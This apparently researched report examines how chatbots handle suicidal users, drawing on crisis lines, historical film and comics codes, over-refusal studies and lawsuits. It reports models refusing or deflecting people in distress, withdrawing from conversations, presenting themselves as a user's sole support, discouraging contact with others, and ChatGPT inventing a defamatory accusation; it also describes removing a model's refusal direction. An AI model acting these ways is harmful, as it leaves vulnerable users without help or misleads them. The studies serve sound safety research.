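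Crisis lines can also do more than refer callers elsewhere. In a later study, Gould and colleagues (2016) collected counsellors' reports on 491 calls from people at imminent risk. In 76 per cent of these calls, the counsellor got the caller to cooperate in staying safe, for instance by agreeing to move away from danger or let someone else help. In 25 per cent, the counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. These are the counsellors' accounts, and some callers may have remembered the calls differently.

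Sending the emergency services can also do harm. Saltz and Leibowicz note that it can be especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. No one can reliably predict who will die, either. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four in every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A service that intervened forcefully in every high-risk case would mostly be intervening with people who would have survived.

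### Which crisis-line methods suit a chatbot

Structured questions are the easiest method to copy. A chatbot can ask directly whether someone is thinking about suicide, and a program can check afterwards whether it did. Human counsellors often skipped the question, so a well-trained chatbot might ask it more consistently.

Supervision could also work if a second program read the whole conversation every few exchanges instead of grading only the latest answer. It could alert the model that the user has mentioned being a burden three times, or that the model has suggested the same helpline four times without asking whether the user called. The model would then write a better answer itself, as a counsellor does after advice from a supervisor. The rewriting experiment in SIM-VAIL suggests that one such correction could help for several exchanges, though SIM-VAIL did not test this kind of supervisor.

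A developer can also copy call monitoring by having clinicians read a sample of long conversations from start to finish, with users' permission. The sample would need to include conversations that no classifier had flagged, or the clinicians would see only the problems the software already detects.

The main difficulty comes when talking isn't enough. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians, unlike AI systems, accept a duty of care, a legal responsibility for a person's safety, and work under enforceable rules about when to act. A counsellor can stay on the line while an ambulance comes or arrange for someone to call back the next day. A chatbot usually gives the user a phone number and leaves the rest to them. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature goes further, but only for users who have already named a contact who has agreed to take part.

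One of the people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested a more modest model. A chatbot might act less like a crisis line and more like a member of the public trained in "Question, Persuade, Refer", who isn't expected to treat anyone but does try to get them to someone who can. Someone with that training who only gave out a phone number would have completed just one of the three steps.

### The delay button

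When a live radio programme takes calls, a producer usually speaks to each caller first, then puts them through to the host. The programme goes out several seconds behind the conversation in the studio. If a caller says something the station can't broadcast, the host or producer presses a button that drops the last few seconds, and listeners hear the programme skip ahead. The equipment then rebuilds the delay, for example by playing the speech slightly slower.

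The same method suits a chatbot when the danger is in a particular phrase, such as a usable detail about a suicide method. It works much less well against gradual agreement, because no single short passage contains the fault. A radio producer has heard the whole call and may decide that the caller is becoming distressed. Software that holds back two sentences to check them for forbidden content can't take the earlier messages into account unless the developer supplies them.

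The button also protects different people in each case. On the radio, it protects listeners from the caller, and the station can drop the call without harming them. A chatbot's user is both the caller and the audience, so a developer who cuts off the conversation may be leaving the person the safeguard was meant to protect.

### Young people who look out for each other

Many conversations about suicide take place between friends, with no professional involved. The #chatsafe guidelines are for young people who talk about suicide online. The Australian youth mental health organisation Orygen published the first edition in 2018, after asking young people and suicide prevention specialists which advice to include.

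Some of the advice is close to WHO's advice to journalists. Before posting about suicide, young people should pause, think about who might see the post and leave out any details of the method. They should also check the comments later, because a harmless post can attract dangerous replies. Few editorial rules cover the conversation that follows publication.

Other advice is for people who think a friend may be suicidal. It encourages them to listen without judging, help the friend find support, and involve a trusted adult or the emergency services if the danger is serious. It also tells them to look after themselves and limit how much help they give.

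There is some evidence that young people find this useful. Louise La Sala and colleagues (2021) tested a social media campaign based on the guidelines with young Australians. Afterwards, participants were more willing to step in when someone seemed suicidal online and felt more confident about communicating safely. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the friends they helped were safer.

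A chatbot could follow much of this advice. It could return to a worrying subject the next time the user writes and ask whether they managed to speak to anyone. The advice on limits is also worth copying, even though a chatbot doesn't need to rest, because a user with a friend who is always available may stop looking for others. The chatbot could tell the user early on that it shouldn't be their only support and help them think of someone else, which would work against the isolation that Dohnány et al. describe.

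This matters especially for young people. Nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

A friend of someone in trouble may know their parents, notice an absence from school or knock on the door. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend, who could have acted on the information.

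## What does review for harm suppress by mistake?

Any reviewer with the power to stop a text will sometimes stop a harmless or helpful one. Researchers call this over-refusal when a chatbot declines or deflects a request it could have answered safely and usefully. This mistake is harder to notice than letting a harmful text through, because nobody sees the film that no studio made or the answer that no user received. Two American codes, one for films and one for comics, show how much harmless or helpful work review can suppress.

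### Two codes that banned too much

Hollywood's trade association adopted the Production Code in March 1930 and enforced it strictly from 1934. The code's administrators reviewed films from all the major studios, while a network's standards department answers to one broadcaster.

Some rules in the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *The Motion Picture Production Code of 1930 (Hays Code)* resemble modern safe messaging. The code required studios to present murder techniques "in a way that will not inspire imitation". It also barred them from showing in detail how to crack a safe, start a fire or smuggle goods.

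Other rules banned whole subjects. Films could not show or imply "sex perversion", which covered homosexuality, or sexual relationships between white and Black people. Sex education, childbirth and the illegal drug trade were also off limits. A film could include one unjust judge but could not make the court system look unjust. For decades, film-makers who wanted a gay character had to hint that the character was gay and hope some of the audience would understand.

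The code's drafters gave reasons for all this but no data. They argued that films needed tighter limits than books because films were more vivid and reached children and adults together. The Payne Fund Studies, 13 projects carried out between 1929 and 1932, later linked frequent filmgoing to delinquency and promiscuity. Macmillan's *Social Psychology Studies* credits them with helping to establish the code, but the code had already been written, so they can only have added to the pressure to enforce it.

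A link between filmgoing and delinquency also doesn't show that one caused the other. Will Hays, who ran the film industry's trade association, later quoted a critic of such research who judged that the findings "are inconsistent and tend to be negative" (Hays (1955), in *The memoirs of Will H. Hays*). Hays had an interest in clearing the industry of blame. According to Koppes, in *Show Stoppers*, the studios also had a business reason to censor themselves, because it helped fend off government control.

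The code required every film to be suitable for all audiences. Television, foreign films, defiant directors and court rulings weakened it from the 1950s on, and in 1968 the industry replaced it with age ratings.

The case against comics was weaker still. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham wanted to keep them from anyone under 16, arguing that all the delinquent children he had studied read them. This proved very little, because so many other children read them too. By 1954 publishers were selling about 1.2 billion comic books a year, mostly to children, according to the Library of Congress (2022).

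After a Senate subcommittee threatened to find other ways of protecting children, the publishers adopted the Comics Code in October 1954. The text, reprinted in History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil*, banned vampires, werewolves and the "walking dead", and barred the words "horror" and "terror" from titles. Stories could not create disrespect for the police or present divorce as desirable. A final clause prohibited anything else that went against the code's "spirit and intent".

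The code had no legal force, but distributors favoured approved titles. EC Comics, which had specialised in horror and crime, cancelled most of its line, and many smaller publishers closed, according to ComicsAlliance. Decades later, the researcher Carol Tilley found in Wertham's papers that he had changed children's ages, distorted their words and left out other causes of their behaviour, the Illinois News Bureau reported. The publishers revised the code in 1971 and 1989. Their association gave away the rights to its seal of approval in 2011, while dissolving (Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *The Comics Code*).

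The evidence that some suicide stories do harm is far stronger than any evidence behind these codes. But it counts against one way of telling a story and doesn't justify banning the subject. The film code had a defensible rule about criminal techniques, but it also had a rule that kept gay people off the screen. A chatbot that won't describe a suicide method is applying the same kind of rule as the one about criminal techniques, while refusing to talk to a suicidal person is closer to keeping gay people off the screen.

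### Why a model refuses someone in distress

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for instructions to commit a crime. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) examined whether this training also makes models refuse people who only say they feel suicidal. They gave eight models posts from three collections on suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including 1,504 posts from a Reddit support forum.

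The models received the post alone, with labels describing its content, with response instructions developed with clinicians, or with both. Another model then judged whether each answer engaged with the person and checked it for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, expressing stigma or giving wrong information.

When the models received only the post, three of them accounted for most of the refusals. Depending on the collection, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21 to 28 per cent of posts, Llama 3.1 8B did so for 10 to 19 per cent, and GPT-4o mini for 3 to 7 per cent. The other five almost always engaged. However, on the Reddit posts, 18 to 64 per cent of a model's answers had at least one fault, depending on the model.

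Labelling the posts made the models refuse less often but did not improve their replies. Llama's refusals on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9 to 1.2 per cent, but its faulty answers rose from 55.5 to 71.8 per cent. The clinicians' instructions worked much better. They told the model to acknowledge what the person had said, ask about their immediate safety and help them find support, with more urgency for more serious cases. Faults fell significantly in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and collection.

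Goel and colleagues also examined the internal states of six of the models to see why they refused. A model's internal state as it processes a request is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over many harmful requests, none about suicide or self-harm, and subtracted the average for harmless requests to get what is called a refusal direction. The further a model's state lies in that direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

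The same direction predicted which posts from people in distress Phi and Llama would refuse. When a refused post was paired with an answered one, the refused post scored higher on it 73 to 93 per cent of the time. So the mechanism that makes a model refuse someone planning a crime probably also makes it refuse someone who confides in it.

Removing the refusal mechanism might seem the obvious solution. The researchers tried this in Phi and Llama, using a set of posts that included all those the model had originally refused. The table gives the results for the Reddit posts:

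| | Phi refused or deflected | Phi's faulty answers | Llama refused or deflected | Llama's faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 35.3% | 44.7% | 34.0% | 48.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 71.9% |
| Labels and clinicians' instructions | 1.7% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

Without the refusal direction, both models answered more people but gave worse answers and mentioned the risk of suicide less often. A developer who only wanted fewer refusals would consider this a success.

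The instructions would probably work less well in use than these results suggest. The same research group helped develop both the instructions and the list of faults, so a model that followed the instructions would tend to do well when checked against the list. The two models in the table are also small, and no one in distress read the answers. Still, the difference between 71 per cent and 3 per cent is too large for these problems to explain easily.

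### Withdrawing without refusing

A model can also withdraw from a conversation while sounding kind. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients talking to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data and code. Each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or a stay in a psychiatric hospital, one per message. After each reply, the participant recorded whether the model had recognised the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, named a particular service and invited the client to keep talking.

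Nearly all of the 829 replies showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 14 per cent invited them to say more. By the seventh message, the model was 16 per cent as likely to offer such an invitation as it had been at the start of the conversation.

Judd and colleagues consider this a hazard in itself. Someone who has confided in a chatbot because they were ashamed to tell anyone else may take its withdrawal as another rejection and stop looking for help. Clinicians aim to stay engaged. Asking patients about suicide doesn't give them the idea and may even reduce suicidal thoughts. In nearly 50 years of research, treatments that addressed suicide directly did consistently better than those that avoided it.

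The study is limited because only one therapist rated each reply. The clients also revealed more with every message, so the model may have been reacting to the length of the conversation rather than to the growing risk. And OLMo is not a widely used product.

More recent chatbots tend to keep talking. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them in September 2026. In 2,550 scripted conversations, a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. While the user was declining help, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5 per cent of their replies.

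But many of the chatbots also stopped suggesting outside help when users declined it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after the tenth. The chatbots that stopped soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues could compare, the newer version stopped sooner than the older one.

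Of the 8,818 replies that did urge the user to get help, only 2 per cent asked what was standing in the way.

### What people in crisis object to

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person got frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. Others felt dismissed.

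Yet after the conversation, 60 per cent of respondents tried a way of coping that the chatbot had suggested, sought professional care, or talked to a friend or relative. The respondents had volunteered through a mental health charity, most were satisfied with the chatbot, and only four had been actively suicidal at the time. Their accounts are therefore more useful for understanding why referrals fail than for estimating how often they do.

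Some people keep quiet because they are afraid of what help might involve. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 21.3 per cent had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One of them looked after a husband with Alzheimer's, who would have had no one to care for him if his spouse went into hospital. Many more respondents (62.4 per cent) had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry someone.

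If a chatbot reacts to the first mention of suicide by sounding like an emergency service, it may remind these people of what they were trying to avoid. Participants in the survey ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Their favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. They disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8 per cent ranked first and 24.8 per cent ranked last.

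Varadarajan and colleagues also scored how much each participant preferred crisis resources and handovers to continued conversation. A positive score meant the participant preferred them, and zero meant no preference. The average was 1.30 among people who had not been suicidal in the past year, 0.54 among those who had, and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. The people referrals are meant for therefore favoured them least, though on average they had almost no preference either way.

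Some academics criticise the script itself. McBain and colleagues, whom Saltz and Leibowicz quote, call a model's hotline referral a "hard stop" and suggest that it could be a missed opportunity. Ajmani and colleagues object that many crisis protocols treat a crisis as a classification problem, in which software detects a risk and displays a phone number whether or not the person is ready to call. They would rather have the chatbot first help the user work out whom to contact and what to say.

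Even mental health professionals disagree somewhat about whether to label people by their level of risk, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. Someone labeled low-risk may act on thoughts they never mentioned, while someone labeled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress but still suffer from how institutions then treat them.

Developers should still be careful about relaxing their safeguards. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54 per cent of participants said that AI had at least once normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, the figure was 90.5 per cent.

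### A cut paragraph and a refused answer

Most readers lose very little when an editor cuts a paragraph from a story about suicide, because they still have the rest of the article, other newspapers and people they can ask. A chatbot's refusal affects one person, who has just confided something and may have nobody else to tell.

It is uncertain how often that is true. In the survey, 40.1 per cent of participants said they had no one they trusted to talk to, and about a third of Ajmani's respondents could not reach a professional or a friend when the crisis came. But 71.3 per cent of the survey's participants were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so the chatbot was seldom their only support, though it may have been the only support available in the middle of the night.

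A chatbot can leave out the details of a method without depriving a suicidal person of anything they need, but ending the conversation may deprive them of what they came for. Developers could easily underrate this harm, since a dangerous answer can lead to a lawsuit, while someone who gives up after a refusal just closes the window. Many of the people refused will also be in no danger, because risky messages are so rare.

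Another argument is that nobody can call an answer harmful without knowing what the person would have done otherwise. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot and talking to the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube, but no better than a stranger. It might have looked worse compared with a friend, but the experiment didn't test that.

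The same reasoning applies to refusals. A refusal may do more good than an excellent answer if it prompts someone to phone their sister, but it may do more harm than a mediocre answer if they spend the night alone with the same thoughts. Developers would need to know how often each happens, and Tappin notes that good evidence on what chatbots replace is hard to collect.

This argument is risky because almost any answer can look acceptable next to the worst alternative. A developer also has more choices than answering badly or refusing, so it is fairer to compare a refusal with the best answer the chatbot could safely have given. Chatbots may also change the alternatives over time. Tappin points out that the friend someone would have called might be busy talking to a chatbot too.

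### Rewriting instead of blocking

Supporters of safe messaging can agree with much of this criticism, because the WHO guidelines restrict how journalists write about suicide but don't forbid the subject. A reviewer who applied the same principle to a chatbot would block few answers and rewrite many more.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have been thinking about death since their partner left, and the model drafts an apology, a statement that it can't help and a phone number. A reviewer that can only block drafts would probably let this one through. If the reviewer could also rewrite, it might keep the number but respond to the break-up first, then ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and whether anything would make it hard to call.

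The best evidence for this approach is an experiment by Goel and colleagues. Telling a model how to respond reduced both refusals and faults, whereas suppressing refusals generally led to more faults. The experiment did not quite test rewriting, because the model received its instructions before it wrote anything. SIM-VAIL tested rewriting finished answers and found a small benefit, but did not compare it with blocking them.

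The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues suggests what a rewrite should add. People whose chatbot had more often suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, with the odds doubling for each step on the survey's frequency scale. Suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no clear link with contacting either a professional or a trusted person. The first link could exist because people who already had someone to turn to mentioned them, which led the chatbot to suggest talking to them. But there is little downside to asking "Is there anyone you could tell tonight?" as well as giving a crisis line number.

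No trial has yet given some people a rewritten answer and others a refusal, then followed up to see who got help. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has tested which ways of continuing such a conversation best encourage people to seek help. For now, the case for rewriting rests on graders' scores, people's stated preferences and what clinicians already do.

Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. When Goel and colleagues labelled posts from X as about self-harm, the share of Gemma 3 27B's answers containing inaccurate information rose from 13.6 to 63.2 per cent. The models' errors included irrelevant or unreliable support services. A program that rewrites answers would therefore need to take phone numbers from a directory that someone keeps up to date.

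Blocking is still the right choice when a chatbot's answer contains usable details of a method, because a rewrite might leave some of them in. In its place, the developer could send a short reply that clinicians wrote in advance to acknowledge what the person said, ask whether they are safe and invite them to keep talking.

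## Who is answerable when a chatbot's answer does harm?

Some harmful answers will reach users no matter how carefully a developer blocks and rewrites output. When a newspaper prints something harmful, readers can find out which editor is responsible, the paper can publish a correction, and in many countries an outside body hears complaints. Chatbot users have little of this, so people who blame a chatbot for a death or an injury have mostly gone to court.

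### How the British press handles complaints

Most of Britain's national newspapers have signed contracts with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has heard complaints since 2014. The Guardian and the Financial Times handle their own complaints. IPSO's members agree to follow the Editors' Code of Practice, which makes editors and publishers responsible for applying it. Under clause 5, they should avoid "excessive detail of the method used" when they report a suicide, to prevent imitation. The clause also recognises their right to report legal proceedings, and an editor can argue that the public interest justified the detail.

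Suppose a local paper's report of an inquest describes the method of suicide in too much detail, and the family complains. The paper normally gets a chance to resolve the complaint first. If it doesn't, IPSO's complaints committee decides whether the paper broke the code. The committee can make the paper publish a correction or the committee's ruling, and can decide where it appears, but it can't award compensation. IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systemic failures, but it fined nobody in its first ten years. Critics also doubt IPSO's independence because newspapers fund it.

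The family still gets a written decision from someone outside the paper on whether a particular article broke a published rule. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules too, but no comparable body decides whether an answer broke them. A user can press the thumbs-down button or write to the company, which judges its own product. A complaints body would also be harder to run for chatbots. Anyone can read the inquest report, but only the user and the company have a copy of the conversation, and a bereaved family may not be able to open the account.

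### Why American publishers seldom paid for injuries

American publishers have long paid damages for libel. But when a reader was physically hurt after following or imitating published material, courts almost always sided with the publisher.

The best-known case began in 1988, when two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. The book was wrong, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, arguing that the book was a defective product and that Putnam was negligent not to check it. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes how a federal appeals court rejected both claims in Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons. Tone works for FIRE, which campaigns for free speech.

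The court treated a book's paper and binding as a product but not its ideas, so product liability law doesn't cover harm caused by the ideas. On negligence, the court found that publishers have no duty to investigate whether their books are accurate. Such a duty might make authors afraid to write about anything that could lead to an injury, including cutting trees and keeping bees.

In Winter, Putnam had bought copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. A chatbot's developer is much more closely involved, since it built the system that wrote the words. The court also acknowledged that earlier judges had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. It suggested in passing that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product too.

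Herceg v. Hustler concerned a 14-year-old boy who died after trying a dangerous sexual practice described in Hustler magazine. The article repeatedly warned readers not to attempt it. A jury awarded damages for incitement to his mother and to the friend who found his body, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 1987. Under the Supreme Court's test, speech loses First Amendment protection as incitement only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and that action is likely to happen. The appeals court found that the article did not even advocate the practice, because it described it and warned against it. Judge Edith Jones objected that this reasoning seemed to stop any state from making pornographers pay for harm they directly caused.

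In McCollum v. CBS, the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and the record company. In 1988 a California appeals court found that the lyrics did not order anyone to act immediately, and that the defendants could not have foreseen this death. It also feared that liability would limit art to what was safe for the most vulnerable listener. According to Tone, a federal court recently used McCollum when it rejected a family's claim against Netflix over 13 Reasons Why. The family had blamed Netflix's algorithm for recommending the series to vulnerable children, but the court replied that "without the content, there would be no claim."

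The main exception is Rice v. Paladin. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland after reading a manual for hit men and following many of its instructions. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders. When Paladin asked the court to end the case early, it conceded, for that request only, that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped this one. In 1997 an appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not protect detailed instructions sold with that intention, because selling them was closer to helping with a crime than to arguing for one. Paladin settled before a trial. Few defendants will concede so much, so the exception is narrow.

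### What a chatbot knows that a book doesn't

All four publishers sent the same words to everyone and knew nothing about the person who was hurt, whereas a chatbot writes for one user, who may have just told it about a suicide plan.

The California court in McCollum drew attention to this difference. An earlier case, Weirum v. RKO General, had held a radio station liable for a live contest in which it urged listeners on as they drove around Los Angeles. Teenagers racing to follow the contest forced another driver off the road. Osbourne's records, the court said, involved no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners." A conversation with a chatbot is highly dynamic, so families suing in California can argue that McCollum itself suggests why their cases are different.

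Tone compares a chatbot instead to a stranger giving advice. In a 1959 Pennsylvania case, a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, and the visitor drowned. The court found that the man was not liable, because an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can decide whether to listen. The comparison works well for a user who wants to fix a leaky roof, but much less well for a child or someone in a suicidal crisis.

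Tone also argues that liability would be harder on AI developers than on newspapers, because developers can't review every sentence before it reaches a reader, as newspapers can, and might refuse to discuss whole subjects to avoid lawsuits. Over-refusal is a real danger, but classifiers can review every sentence even though human reviewers can't. A developer can't reasonably be expected to foresee everything users might do with an answer about chemistry, but it can much more easily foresee that someone who has said they are suicidal may act on details of a method.

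That argument helps show negligence but not intent. A classifier's flag doesn't prove that anyone at the company wanted the user to come to harm, or even knew about the conversation. A claim like the one in Rice would therefore probably fail.

### Is the answer speech or part of a product?

Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot app Character.AI, relied on the old media cases when Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots wrote, and that chatbots deserved the same protection as books, films and video games.

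This argument doesn't depend on a computer program having rights. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. The foreign governments that sent it may have had no First Amendment rights, but the people who wanted to read it did. A user could similarly have a right to read an answer that no person wrote.

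Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, also argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. If courts agree, most negligence claims would probably fail unless families could meet the demanding incitement test that defeated the plaintiffs in *Herceg*. A chatbot's calm answer to a question about a suicide method would be unlikely to count as incitement, however dangerous the answer.

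In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left open whether the output is speech, because she was deciding only whether the case could continue.

Conway also let the product liability claims go ahead, but only for defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*). The alleged defects included failing to confirm users' ages and giving them too little control over indecent content. Google could also be liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the app ran on Google's technology and that Google had helped to integrate it (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*). The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals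 court has reviewed these rulings.

Separating the design from the words is a sensible compromise, and Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that a court has since done something similar in a social media addiction case. This separation is harder to make for a chatbot than for most products. Dobson Santiago observes that a lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever it communicates, but when a chatbot is built to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate language, the defect is what it tells the teenager.

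The lack of a second reader is hard to classify as a matter of either design or speech. Whether to check answers before sending them is a design decision, like whether to fit a blade guard. But to show that the missing check mattered, a family would have to point to particular words it should have stopped, and the company would then reply that the family is really suing over speech. Claims about missing age checks avoid this problem because a court can judge them without reading the chatbot's answers.

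### Whose words are they in Germany?

A regional court in Munich took a different approach on 28 May 2026, in the ruling that prompted Schneier and Sanders to write about Google's duties as a publisher. Google's AI Overviews had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant in what other websites publish, so it becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court treated AI Overviews differently because the software combined its sources into a new account and made claims that none of the cited pages contained. Google had introduced and controlled the system, so the court treated the claims as Google's own.

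Google could not rely on the leniency that German courts show to search engines either. The courts are lenient because people could not use the internet without search. In this case, the court reasoned that links already make the internet usable and that users don't need a written summary. It also rejected the argument that users should verify the summary themselves.

The ruling is an interim injunction, so it doesn't settle the matter. Courts in Hamburg, Frankfurt and Hamm have reached similar conclusions under other branches of German law, though the Frankfurt court did so only in principle. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may decide whether this approach stands.

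All these German cases concern false, unfair or misleading statements. The courts did not decide what a company owes a suicidal user who receives an accurate but dangerous answer. But if an answer counts as the company's own words, the company can't excuse itself by saying the chatbot acted independently.

### Do warnings and reasonable care protect a developer?

American defamation law is more lenient toward developers. Walters v. OpenAI arose after a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and the chatbot invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The journalist soon established that this was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

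The ruling had three separate grounds. First, ChatGPT's replies to the journalist had included warnings about its limits, and OpenAI's terms also warned of errors, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters had not shown what a more careful company would have done. If the possibility of mistakes were enough for liability, OpenAI would be liable however careful it was. Third, Walters had suffered no loss for which damages were available.

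Other judges may not follow Walters. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim against Google over false accusations in the output of its earlier chatbot, Bard (Claims Journal (2026)). The judge ruled before either side had gathered evidence, an earlier stage than in Walters, so the two rulings don't necessarily conflict.

Warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes do little for safety in a conversation about suicide. They may stop users from believing a false story about a radio host, but they do nothing about a usable detail of a suicide method, which is dangerous because it is correct.

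The ruling on care is more relevant. Walters lost partly because he could not name a precaution OpenAI should have taken, but a bereaved family often can. Adam Raine's parents say that OpenAI already had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Every safeguard one developer publishes gives plaintiffs an example of what another could have done. A developer has a better defence if it can show that it tested a check before release and knew how often the check failed.

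### A shield in one country and a burden in another

Calling AI companies publishers could reduce their responsibility in the United States, although critics who use the label usually want them to accept more. If ChatGPT's answers are like the contents of a book, OpenAI can rely on Winter and McCollum when a user is hurt, so plaintiffs do better by calling ChatGPT a product. In Germany, when a company's chatbot makes a false statement about someone, treating the statement as the company's own makes the company directly liable.

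In the United States, Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. A developer that wants this protection has to argue that its chatbot's words came from someone else, which is difficult when the company's own model composed them. In Garcia, Character Technologies relied on the First Amendment instead. Being a publisher in the ordinary sense therefore helps a company against claims for physical injury but can hurt it in a libel case.

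A third possibility comes from a new product liability directive, which EU countries are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. But its introductory text says that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. European courts may therefore have to decide, as American ones are doing now, whether a harmful answer is a fault in the software or only bad information.

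### The suits against OpenAI

By August 2026 one tracker had counted nearly 100 liability cases against American AI developers, according to Tone. The largest group concerns ChatGPT. In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve suits from several counties to proceed together in San Francisco, so that one judge could handle the questions they share. The plaintiffs' lawyers had described eight of the suits in their request, and five of those were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)).

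There were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees them, appointed a team of lawyers in August to lead the plaintiffs' side. Microsoft is also a defendant (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

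The plaintiffs use several legal theories, and a missing check matters more to some than to others:

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | How a missing check could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm, however careful the company was | The missing check could be the defect |
| Negligence | The company owed the user a duty of care, broke it and so caused the harm | A careful company might have had one |
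| Negligence per se | The company broke a law meant to prevent this kind of harm | Only if a law required the check |
| Failure to warn | The company did not warn of a danger it knew or should have known about | Only if users should have been told that nobody checks the answers |

OpenAI's liability depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, which would put it outside strict product liability, while the families argue that design choices such as encouraging emotional closeness are product defects. By early December, no verdict had been reported in any of the coordinated cases. In a separate case, Google has argued that a chatbot's changing output is not a suitable target for product liability (Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

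Even if ChatGPT is a product, each family has to prove that it contributed to the death. Calvert points out that many factors influence a suicide, and OpenAI makes the same argument in its answer to the Raine family. WHO's advice to journalists, that no suicide has a single cause, could help the defence. But under California law, a family can win by showing that the product was a substantial factor, even if it wasn't the only cause. This will still be difficult when someone had been suicidal for years before using it.

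Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that their precautions were adequate.

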